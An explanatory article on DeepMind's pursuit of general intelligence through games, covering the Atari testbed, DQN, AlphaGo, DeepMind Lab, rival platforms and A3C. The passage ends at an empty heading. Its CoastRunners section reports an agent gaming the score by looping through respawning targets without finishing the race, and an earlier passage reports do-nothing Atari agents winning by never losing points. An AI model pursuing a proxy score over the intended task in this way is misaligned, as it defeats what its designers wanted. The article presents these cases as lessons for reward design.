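# DeepMind's 2016 goal of artificial general intelligence and the use of game environments to pursue and test it

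## What DeepMind meant by general intelligence and why it chose games

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do or learn the wide range of tasks that people can. Definitions differ, and researchers have never settled on a test for it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London company DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. DeepMind took AGI as its goal from the beginning and worked on it mainly through games. By the spring of 2016 its programs had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and its AlphaGo program had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. That December, DeepMind released DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world built on the engine of the 1999 shooting game Quake III Arena, so that researchers elsewhere could train and test agents in it.

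An agent is a program that receives observations from an environment, here usually a game, and chooses actions in it. A testbed is a game that researchers use both to develop agents and to compare them. People still dispute whether success in a testbed is evidence of general intelligence. DeepMind's case that it could be starts from an idea of intelligence that comes from reinforcement learning.

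### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent responds with an action, and the environment sends the next observation and reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both from which actions lead to reward.

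Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the loop with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show, and a correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to always guess 1. If each coin instead landed heads nine times in ten, 2 would be right 81% of the time, and a player who kept count would notice and switch.

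An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, and training is a search for a better policy. "Always say one" is a policy, and so is "say whatever has come up most often so far", which uses the whole history of the game, not just the last toss.

An episode is one complete play of a task, say sixty tosses. If the organiser swaps in coins with a new bias before each episode, the answer that worked last time may fail, and the agent has to find the right guess again. Game developers can vary episodes in a similar way through procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes new levels or maps, so that an agent cannot rely on memory alone. Transfer is better or faster performance on one task because of training on another, as when practice with two coins helps an agent master three sooner. An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of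 skill. The reinforcement-learning agents of 2016 usually needed far more playing time than a person to master the same game.

Raw scores do not compare across games, since a thousand points may be a triumph in one and a poor start in another. Researchers therefore rescale them against two fixed points, random play and a human reference player:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

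Over sixty rounds with fair coins, random guessing earns $20 on average, and a person who always says "one" earns $30. An agent that averages $27 scores (27 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20), or 70%. An agent that always says "zero" averages $15 and scores −50%.

The score depends on who the human player was and how long that person had practised. Where random play does almost as well as a person, the denominator is small, so small gains look very large. Mean scores can also be misleading. An agent that scores 1,000% on one game and 0% on nine others has a mean of 100%, the same as an agent that matches the human player on all ten, but their medians are 0% and 100%.

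### The mission as DeepMind stated it, 2010 to 2016

Hassabis named the goal publicly in August 2010, before DeepMind formally existed, in a San Francisco talk titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he rejected two older approaches: writing out by hand all the rules a thinking machine would need, and copying the brain's physical wiring. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods of processing information, such as its replay of experiences during sleep. The new company's mission statement was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

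Legg was already connecting this goal with games in 2011. An interviewer asked him what milestone would make him expect human-level machine intelligence within about five years. He described a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perceptual input and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

Hassabis gave the clearest statement of what "general" meant in a lecture at the British Museum in November 2015. According to Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, he described AGI as "the idea of a general learning system" and contrasted it with narrow AI, which engineers build for one specific task. His example of narrow AI was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not play noughts and crosses, and nothing in its code would have helped it do so. Hassabis also said that human-level general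 AI was "many decades away".

Four months later, the morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee, Hassabis spoke to Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. He said DeepMind was founded on the principle that the only way to intelligence is "learning from the ground up" and being general. DeepMind was interested in games as a testbed for its algorithms, which it ultimately aimed to apply to large real-world problems.

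AlphaGo fits this description awkwardly, because the program that beat Lee could not play noughts and crosses either. Hassabis presented the way it had acquired its skill as general. Programmers had put the knowledge of chess grandmasters into Deep Blue's rules, while AlphaGo had learned from practice and study, starting with records of human play that Hassabis hoped to do without. So "general" could mean one learning method that masters many tasks, with a separate training run for each, or one agent that can do many things. Improving the method would not necessarily produce a more general agent.

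In late 2016, Vinyals (2016) wrote in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* that DeepMind's purpose was to develop programs that "can learn to solve any complex problem" without being told how. A month later, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*, by Beattie, Leibo, Legg and colleagues (2016), started from the premise that AI "needs to be general". It said that agents should work across a wide range of tasks, adapt to changing circumstances, and learn from raw inputs and rewards without being programmed in advance. The research programme aimed to develop both more capable agents and more complex environments to train and evaluate them in.

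These statements describe general intelligence in terms of learning and breadth. Only the remark about decades uses human ability as the standard. That standard is more prominent in later accounts. A 2023 TIME profile of Legg, for instance, describes AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. That is a different target and shouldn't be read into DeepMind's 2016 goal.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

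Legg had tried to define intelligence precisely before DeepMind existed. He and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of optimal learning agents, surveyed about seventy informal definitions and distilled them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) opens with the same words but presents them as a definition of *general* intelligence.

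The formula behind the words is short:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, treated as just its policy. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

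The weights must be unequal because equal weights cannot be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Similarly, an agent in an unknown environment scores higher on average under these weights if it acts on the simple explanation. A complex environment in this sense can still be easy, as when an intricate world gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

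In a toy case with only three environments, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, the formula gives them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in the 2-bit world | In the 3-bit world | In the 5-bit world | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Generalist at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.284 |
| Generalist at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |
| Specialist in the most complex world | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |

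The break-even point against the specialist in the simplest world is about 0.615, so the generalist at 0.7 beats that specialist and the one at 0.6 loses. Under this measure, perfection in one simple world can therefore outweigh middling competence everywhere. The specialist in the most complex world scores far lower, and a generalist would overtake it with only 0.08 in each world. Deep Blue is in a similar position, because chess takes a long program to describe and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue scores next to nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has produced the best rewards after each observation.

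The measure is based only on results. An agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table would count as intelligent if it did well, however much computation it used. Slow learning does lower an agent's score, because the agent misses rewards while it learns, but François Chollet's rival definition of 2019 measures the efficiency of learning itself.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what all the shorter programs do, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify every program that never stops. Legg and Veness (2011) approximated Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, while Legg was at DeepMind. They generated random programs in a language with a handful of symbols, treated each program as an environment, discarded those that ran too long, and averaged the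 agent's rewards over the rest. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so simpler environments automatically count for more in the average.

The choice of language is a deeper problem. A program has a length only relative to some reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it, and an environment that is short to describe on one machine may be long on another. In the toy case, if a different machine swaps the lengths of the 2-bit and 5-bit worlds, the two specialists swap their scores of 0.250 and 0.031, although neither has changed. Switching machines shifts every K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is fairly harmless for complexity alone. But the formula puts K in an exponent, so a shift of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent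 agents and simple machines, and admitted that they had no elegant solution.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) called the score "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Part of their argument uses a world in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. If the machine gives this world 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. Even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that is optimal by construction for its own machine, can score near the minimum on another.

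They acknowledge that their machines are contrived, and no sensible tester would pick one. But they found no principled way to rule such machines out. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, objects at an earlier step. It endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

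These results weaken the formula more than the informal definition. They leave little hope of a neutral score, because anyone who tests for general intelligence has to choose environments and weights, as when human-normalised scores are averaged equally over fifty games. Legg and Veness saw this need to choose as an opportunity. They suggested that, since people want agents that can cope with the real world, a more elaborate reference machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. DeepMind Lab has both. The 2016 paper does not cite that passage, so the connection is an inference, but a natural one because Legg co-wrote both works.

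### The case for games

Much of the case for using games is practical. An agent that learns by trial and error needs an enormous number of trials, and a robot can attempt them only in real time and on expensive hardware. Games run faster and cost less, and developers can run many copies at once. They are also safer, since an agent can crash a simulated car repeatedly without hurting anyone.

Games also have scores. "It's very easy to measure progress", Hassabis said in the 2015 lecture that Bell reported, because the score shows whether a change to an algorithm has helped. The score also serves as the reward for training. Hassabis explained to Byford that it is more useful in some games than in others. Most Atari games give points for many small things, which guide the agent as it learns. Go gives one result at the end, so the learner has to work out which of a hundred or more moves led to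 it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. Outside games there is often no score at all, so an agent that does well with frequent points has had help that most real tasks would not provide.

Popular games also have expert players against whom an agent can be measured, though the comparison is fair only if the agent plays under similar limits. For StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players act simultaneously, Vinyals wanted to limit agents to a human rate of actions per minute, on the grounds that very fast control does not necessarily demonstrate intelligence.

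The last argument for games comes from *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017), which said it was crucial to use games that people play well and that nobody designed for AI research. Researchers who build their own test may unintentionally fill it with problems that suit their methods, which the designers of Space Invaders had no reason to do. DeepMind Lab, released eight months before this August 2017 statement, does not meet the condition, because DeepMind built the platform for AI research, although its engine came from a commercial game.

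DeepMind also built its own world because it thought general intelligence might depend on rich surroundings. In the DeepMind Lab paper, Beattie and colleagues argue that the only known examples of general-purpose intelligence arose from evolution, development and learning, grounded in real physics and the senses of animals. They suggest that some unknown but perhaps large share of that intelligence may result directly from rich surroundings and be unlikely to arise without them. Robots would be one way to provide such surroundings, but they are slow and expensive. A sufficiently detailed virtual world might provide them at the speed of software. In the announcement, Beattie and colleagues write that a person who grew up in a world like Space Invaders or Pac-Man would probably not have achieved much general intelligence.

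If that is right, a first-person 3D world is both a harder test than Atari and a better environment for developing general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require this, since it treats a 3D maze as one of infinitely many computable environments, and a fairly complex one. The evidence is also thin. Every animal that shows general intelligence had rich surroundings, but also a body, a long evolutionary history and a need to stay alive, and nobody can tell from those cases which of these was responsible. DeepMind accordingly hedges the claim with "possible" and "potentially". An agent that developed broad abilities from text alone, or from flat and simple games, would be evidence against it.

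## The game environments of 2012 to 2016

Four researchers, most of them at the University of Alberta in Canada, turned Atari games into a shared testbed in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). They wanted to test agents for "general competency", which meant putting many different tasks behind a single interface. One of them, Joel Veness, had just worked with Legg on approximating the universal intelligence measure. Their software runs on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with more than 500 games.

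At each step, the agent receives the screen (160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours) and picks one of 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in the score. The console had 128 bytes of working memory, so a modern computer can run its games at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed.

Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers tune their methods on a few games, then test them, ideally only once, on games they had held out. The Alberta group used five games for tuning and fifty others, drawn at random, for testing. The agents still learned every test game from scratch, over 5,000 episodes, so holding games out only stopped the researchers from tailoring their methods to those games. This mattered for DISCO, a method that tried to pick out objects on the screen, which did reasonably well on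 the tuning games but far worse on the test games.

The learning agents beat simple baselines, such as repeating one action throughout, in 40 of 55 games, but no method did well in every game. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, seemed to need planning far beyond what their agents could do.

### DQN

For most of the 2012 agents, researchers wrote procedures that turned each screen image into a list of features, such as which colours appeared in which part of the picture, and the agents learned only how much weight to give each feature. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) learned the features too. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a neural network the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had it output one number for each available action.

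That number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes the action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. After each action, the estimate can be compared with a better-informed one:

target = reward just received + γ × (highest Q-value on the next screen)

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network's estimate for "move left" is 4.0. The agent moves left, scores nothing, and reaches a screen where the best action has an estimated value of 5.0. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 4.95, and training raises the network's estimate from 4.0 towards 4.95. Over millions of frames, these corrections raise the estimates for earlier moves that lead to points.

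Earlier attempts to combine this method with neural networks had often been unstable. Successive screens are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order can adjust too much to its most recent play. DQN therefore kept its most recent million frames in memory and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. The 2015 version also calculated its training targets with a second copy of the network and updated that copy only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift every time the main network changed. To find new strategies, the 2013 agent began by acting entirely at random and gradually reduced its random actions to one in ten.

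Games also differ greatly in how many points they award. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use the same settings for every game. But an agent trained this way could not tell a ten-point target from a thousand-point one.

The 2013 version played seven games, beating all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in February 2015 by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, reported results on 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score is 100%, it scored above 75% on 29 games. The paper treats 75% as human level, and DQN fell short of even that level on the other 20.

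DQN did best at Video Pinball, Boxing, Breakout, Star Gunner and Robotank. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, it averaged 401.2 points against the tester's 31.8. It learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through to destroy bricks from behind. In Space Invaders, the network gave high values both to screens full of enemies and to nearly clear ones, because clearing a screen brings a new wave to shoot.

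DQN did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Asteroids. It scored 2.5% at Private Eye and 0% at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to complete a long sequence of moves before scoring any points. An agent that explores by pressing random buttons almost never gets that far, and DQN can't learn which moves lead to points until it has scored some.

DQN's human-normalised score of 1,708% at Boxing needs careful interpretation, because the scale depends heavily on the human player. In the 2012 experiments, a beginner averaged −2 points at Boxing, random play averaged −1, and the best learning agent averaged 44. On a scale with random play at 0% and that beginner at 100%, the agent would have scored −4,500%.

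A separate network was trained from scratch for each of the 49 games, so nothing learned in Breakout helped in Pong. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of challenging tasks. That description fits the learning method, which needed no changes between an early 3D racing game and a boxing match, but each trained network could play only one game. Kumaran and Hassabis also pointed out that people learn Breakout quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas DQN started every game without such knowledge.

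Later agents closed most of the gap in scores. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 used an extra controller to adjust how it learned in each game. Juliani, Berges and colleagues report in *Unity* (2018) that Agent57 still needed orders of magnitude more training time than people on many of the games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that research groups tested their Atari agents in very different ways, which made published scores hard to compare.

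### AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, a deeper achievement in a much narrower field. One of its networks learned to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another estimated which side would win from a given board position. During a match, a search procedure used both networks to look ahead along the most promising lines of play.

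AlphaGo's search needed the exact rules of Go to work out the board after each possible move. DQN had no model of its games and learned only from the screen and the score. The same DQN program could be trained on another Atari game, whereas AlphaGo would have needed new rules to play another board game and, for a similar start, new records of expert play. Once trained, however, AlphaGo and a DQN network could each play only one game. DeepMind's two best-known results therefore left open whether a single agent could learn many tasks and use what it had learned in new ones.

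### DeepMind Lab

DeepMind Lab let researchers create many tasks in one world. The software uses ioquake3, a volunteer-maintained version of the Quake III Arena engine, and replaces the original artwork with science-fiction scenery. According to the announcement by Beattie and colleagues, the agent's body is a floating orb that moves with thrusters and carries a swivelling camera. The agent sees the world from the orb's position, so most of the level is out of sight at any moment, whereas most Atari games show the whole playing field on the screen.

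The engine runs in lock step with the agent. It computes a frame, sends the observation and waits until the agent returns an action. Slow computation therefore does not put an agent at a disadvantage, and the same program can run on fast or slow hardware without changing the task. A researcher can also have each action repeated over several frames.

The agent's basic observation is a colour image. The platform can also provide the distance to whatever each pixel shows, much as a robot's range sensor would, and the agent's speed of movement and rotation. Beattie and colleagues found that pixels and reward were enough for training, and suggested using the depth and velocity data mainly for further analysis. An agent can do several things at once: move forwards or backwards, sidestep, look left or right, look up or down, jump, crouch and, in some levels, fire a tagging device.

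Researchers can write their own levels in standard Quake III map editors or as plain text files in which an asterisk is a piece of wall, P is a starting point, and H and I are doors. Scripts in the programming language Lua control what happens in a level, including rewards, objects, computer-controlled opponents and when the level restarts. A script can also generate a new map while an agent trains.

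Speed depended on the hardware. On a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, an agent acting at random in one of the mazes received nearly 1,000 frames a second at 84 by 84 pixels, compared with about 200 without the card. At 320 by 240 pixels, it received 950 with the card and 27 without, so researchers who wanted sharper images needed a graphics card.

DeepMind released thirteen example levels of four kinds.

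**Fruit gathering.** In two levels with fixed maps, apples give a small reward, melons give a large one and lemons carry a small penalty. The paper states the goal of these levels but doesn't tie them to a particular ability. An agent has to at least tell the fruits apart by sight and steer towards the apples and melons. It has to learn that lemons are bad by touching them.

Six levels test whether an agent can find its way to a goal in a maze that stays the same in every episode. The agent starts from a random position each time. In three of the levels the goal never moves, so an agent can learn one route from each place. In the other three the goal moves between episodes, and the best approach is to search for it once, then use knowledge of the maze to return to it quickly from anywhere. This requires long-term memory of the layout and short-term memory of the goal's location in the current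 episode.

One level tests exploration by building a different maze at the start of each three-minute episode, so a memorised map is useless. An agent should learn the layout quickly, then use the remaining time to return to the goal as often as possible. Training has to teach the agent how to learn new mazes, and the agent then has to learn each particular maze within the three minutes.

In four laser tag levels, the agent earns a point each time it tags an opponent by reducing the opponent's shield to zero. These levels come closest to ordinary Quake III play. Beattie and colleagues meant them to test whether an agent can aim precisely, anticipate where opponents will go, and strategically hold the places where equipment appears. The many moving objects also test whether it can cope with a cluttered scene. Two levels give the opponents random colours and textures in every episode, so an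 agent cannot learn to recognise them by a fixed appearance.

The levels cover more abilities than a single Atari game, but the 2016 release was a set of tools and not yet a standard benchmark. Beattie and colleagues did not specify how to combine scores from different levels and set no levels aside for testing, so researchers could train and test an agent in the same fixed maze. DeepMind had trained early agents on the platform before releasing it.

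### ViZDoom, Project Malmo and Universe

Three other platforms appeared in 2016, and two of them had the same declared goal as DeepMind Lab. The exception was ViZDoom, from Poznan University of Technology in Poland. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) wanted a first-person world for agents that learn from images, because Atari games are two-dimensional and show the scene from outside. They compared seven shooting games and chose Doom, from 1993. They rejected Quake III Arena because it lacked scripting and its network design made it hard to control. DeepMind later added Lua scripting to Quake III Arena for its own platform.

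Because Doom is an old game, ViZDoom runs extremely fast, producing almost 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, against 35 in normal play. It can wait for the agent to act, as DeepMind Lab does, or run in real time. To test whether learning was possible, Kempka and colleagues placed an agent that could sidestep or shoot opposite a motionless monster. The agent gained 101 points for a kill and lost 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action, so the quickest possible kill scored 100. An agent similar to DQN learned this task, and other agents learned to collect the right objects in a maze. Learning was generally faster when the agent repeated each action for several frames instead of choosing again at every frame.

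Microsoft released Project Malmo in July 2016. It adds code to Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world of blocks, dig up materials and build with them. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, presented it as support for the field's push towards AGI, which they thought needed flexible agents that learn diverse tasks in complex environments. NeurIPS's *Project Malmo*, the summary of a demonstration at a 2016 machine-learning conference, says Minecraft was chosen because it is open-ended and lets players cooperate and be creative. Unlike a shooting game or a race, Minecraft sets no particular goal, so researchers have to supply the tasks and rewards. In *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research* (2016), a Microsoft article from the launch, Johnson said academics were already producing research with it.

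OpenAI, then a year-old research company, announced Universe on 5 December 2016, two days after DeepMind's announcement. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) described the platform as a way of "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" across games, websites and other programs. OpenAI's stated goal was a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. It gave AlphaGo as an example of narrow AI because AlphaGo could not be told the rules of another board game and then play it. On launch day, Clark (2016), an OpenAI employee, suggested in the newsletter *Import AI* that environments and computing power, rather than fixed datasets, were AI's "new strategic battleground".

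Universe let an agent use a computer program as a person would, by receiving the screen's pixels and sending back key presses and mouse movements. Each program ran on a remote desktop. The first release had about a thousand Flash games, the Atari games, and 80 small browser tasks, which ranged from clicking a particular button to answering an email in a simulated inbox. In principle, the same interface worked for any program a person could use.

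This breadth made training harder. Every game stored its score differently in memory, so OpenAI had no general way to read it there and used a second neural network to read the digits off the screen. Only about 100 of the Flash games had rewards at the start. The programs also ran in real time, so OpenAI warned in the instructions that agents could not take "thinking breaks". Over the public internet, an observation took about 110 milliseconds to arrive and an action about 30 to take effect.

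One early agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored −11 on the same version. The game ran at four times normal speed, so the gap was partly due to reflexes.

| | ViZDoom | Project Malmo | DeepMind Lab | Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **View** | First person | First person | First person | Whatever the program displays |
| **Source game** | Doom | Minecraft | Quake III Arena | Flash and Atari games, browser tasks |
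| **Observations** | Pixels, optional depth, health and ammunition | Images and data from the game | Pixels, optional depth and velocity | Pixels of a remote desktop |
| **Actions** | Game buttons and mouse movements | Moving, and using or breaking blocks | Moving, looking, jumping, crouching, tagging | Key presses and mouse movements |
| **Who can write tasks** | Any user, with free map editors | Any user, within Minecraft's rules | Any user, with Lua, map editors or text files | At launch OpenAI, with permission from the programs' owners |
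| **Stated aim** | Research on learning from images | Flexible agents on the way to AGI | AGI research | Measuring and training general intelligence |
| **Later fate** | Host of competitions between agents | Starting point for MineRL; no longer actively maintained by 2023 | DeepMind turned to Unity; no longer actively maintained by 2023 | OpenAI replaced it with Gym Retro in 2018 |

### Why OpenAI gave up Universe

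OpenAI promised to release a benchmark for transfer within weeks of launching Universe. It published one in April 2018, but on a different platform, Gym Retro, and a notice on Universe's code page now directs users there. OpenAI doesn't explain the switch in the notice, but Gym Retro's design suggests some of the reasons.

Gym Retro runs old console games in emulators, much as the Arcade Learning Environment does. According to *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), each game comes with a file that lists where the console's memory holds the score and other information. The software reads the reward directly from memory, which avoids misread scores and network delays. The game advances only when the agent acts, so the agent can take time to compute between actions. In exchange, OpenAI gave up the idea of an agent that could use any program. By May 2018, Gym Retro covered more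 than 1,000 games, but no websites or office software.

The first benchmark used 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, with 11 held out for testing. An agent could practise on the other 47, then had a million steps on each test level, equivalent to about 18 hours of play. Practice clearly transferred for an algorithm called PPO, which averaged 3,128 points on the test levels after practising on the training levels, compared with 1,489 when it started each test level from scratch. But four people who had two hours of practice and then one hour on each test level averaged 7,438. Another program, which ignored the screen and repeated the button presses that had earned the most, scored 1,904, more than PPO without practice.

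Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the browser tasks, gave a more basic explanation in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random on a web page almost never does anything that earns a reward, so it doesn't learn. Karpathy thought the project came far too early. Today's agents can use computers because they start from large language models, which already contain useful knowledge of what is on the screen. He called the whole emphasis on reinforcement learning in games "a misstep" and said he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI.

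Karpathy was speaking with nine years of hindsight, but OpenAI's results at the time support his account of the browser tasks. In the launch announcement, the company reported that agents learning by trial and error had explored poorly on some of these tasks, while imitation learning from human demonstrations had solved them. The results give less support to the case against games in general, because the same agents made progress on Pong and several racing games, where rewards came often.

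### From Quake III to Unity

DeepMind continued to use games but switched to Unity, a commercial engine that studios use to make many kinds of games. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (November 2020), Carter, Sanchez and colleagues explained the switch, writing that DeepMind Lab was excellent for learning navigation but poor for learning common-sense notions such as how objects move and affect one another.

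That was a serious limitation, because Beattie and colleagues had argued for the platform on the basis of its physical richness and said its physics was more naturalistic than that of its rivals. But the engine dated from 1999, and its designers had built it for running and shooting. Moving through a maze teaches an agent a lot about space, but very little about what happens when one block falls on another.

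Juliani and colleagues made similar criticisms. They found DeepMind Lab's graphics and physics dated and its tasks restricted to a first-person view, and they faulted Malmo for Minecraft's rudimentary physics. They classed both as platforms for one kind of task, and Unity as a general platform that could support almost any task. They worked for the company that sells Unity, but DeepMind had reached much the same view of its own software.

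Unity gave DeepMind realistic physics, better lighting and a programming language, C#, that gives access to every part of the engine. DeepMind ran many copies of each game at once, as fast as the processors allowed, whether or not the pace was steady enough for a human player. The language also mattered to outside researchers. DeepMind Lab required experiments to be written in Lua, which far fewer researchers know than Python, as Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Animal-AI Environment*, their paper on a Unity world for testing agents on tasks from animal psychology.

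### CoastRunners

Every platform of this period relied on the game score both as the reward for training and as the measure of success. On 21 December 2016, sixteen days after launching Universe, OpenAI published a case in which the score failed in both roles. The game was CoastRunners, a motorboat race in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress in the race.

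OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained agent instead found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there indefinitely, timing its turns to hit the targets as they returned. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. On a human-normalised scale, the agent would count as better than human even though it never finished the race.

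The algorithm had worked as intended, since it found a way to collect a lot of reward. The mistake was treating the score as the task. People who play CoastRunners know that the goal of a boat race is to finish, so the designers did not need to award points for finishing. This weakens the case for using games that were not designed for AI research, because their scoring was designed for players who already understand the goal.

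In an earlier, milder example from the 2012 Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best of all their agents and baselines in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape was the one that did nothing, because an agent that never acts cannot lose points.

OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could copy human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could watch it play and rate its performance. It could also practise on many racing games first and learn that the goal is usually to finish, although OpenAI warned that a lesson from one set of games might be wrong in another.

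A DeepMind (2020) article on similar failures treated the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they depend only on the agent's progress, so that going backwards loses exactly the reward gained by going forwards and a full circle gains nothing. The targets did not meet this condition because they gave reward again on every lap.

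The Sonic benchmark has a safer kind of reward because the total depends on how far right the character has travelled. It can still mislead an agent that looks only a short way ahead. In one underwater level, the route runs right and then doubles back to the left, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to return to the earlier furthest point. Nichol and colleagues therefore trained their own agents with a modified reward that rewarded each new furthest point and did not penalize turning back.

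## What agents learned in DeepMind Lab, 2016 to 2019

For most of a year before it released DeepMind Lab, DeepMind trained agents in the software's internal forerunner, a 3D world called Labyrinth. The early agents each learned a single level. By 2018, DeepMind was training one agent on thirty levels at once, which came closer to its stated goal of generality.

### A3C

DQN relied on a store of past frames to keep its learning stable. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar effect without the store. They ran many copies of an agent at once, each in its own copy of the game, and every agent updated one shared network. At any moment the agents were in different places doing different things, so the network never trained for long on near-identical screens.

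The best version was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its network has two outputs. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates the value of the current view, meaning the discounted reward that the agent will collect from there on. After a short run of k steps, each copy works out how much better things went than the critic had estimated:

advantage = discounted rewards over the k steps + γ^k × V(last view) − V(first view)

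Suppose γ is 0.99 and the critic values the first view at 5. Over three steps the agent collects rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and ends at a view the critic values at 6. The advantage is 0.99 + 5.82 − 5, or about 1.8. Because this is positive, training makes the first action more likely at the first view and raises the critic's estimate of that view. A small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out discourages the agent from settling on one habit too early.

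In Labyrinth, every 60-second episode began in a newly generated maze. Each apple was worth 1 point. Entering a portal earned 10 points, moved the agent to a random spot and brought back all the apples. The agent received only colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Its network included an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next and so can serve as a memory.

The agent averaged about 50 points, the equivalent of four trips through the portal and ten apples. Mnih and colleagues concluded that it had learned a reasonable general strategy for exploring mazes. But they didn't report scores for human or random play on this task, so it is hard to tell how good 50 points was.

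A3C also took little computing power to train. With a separate network trained for each of 57 Atari games, it reached a median human-normalised score of 113% after four days on 16 CPU cores, compared with 48% for DQN after eight days on a GPU.

### UNREAL

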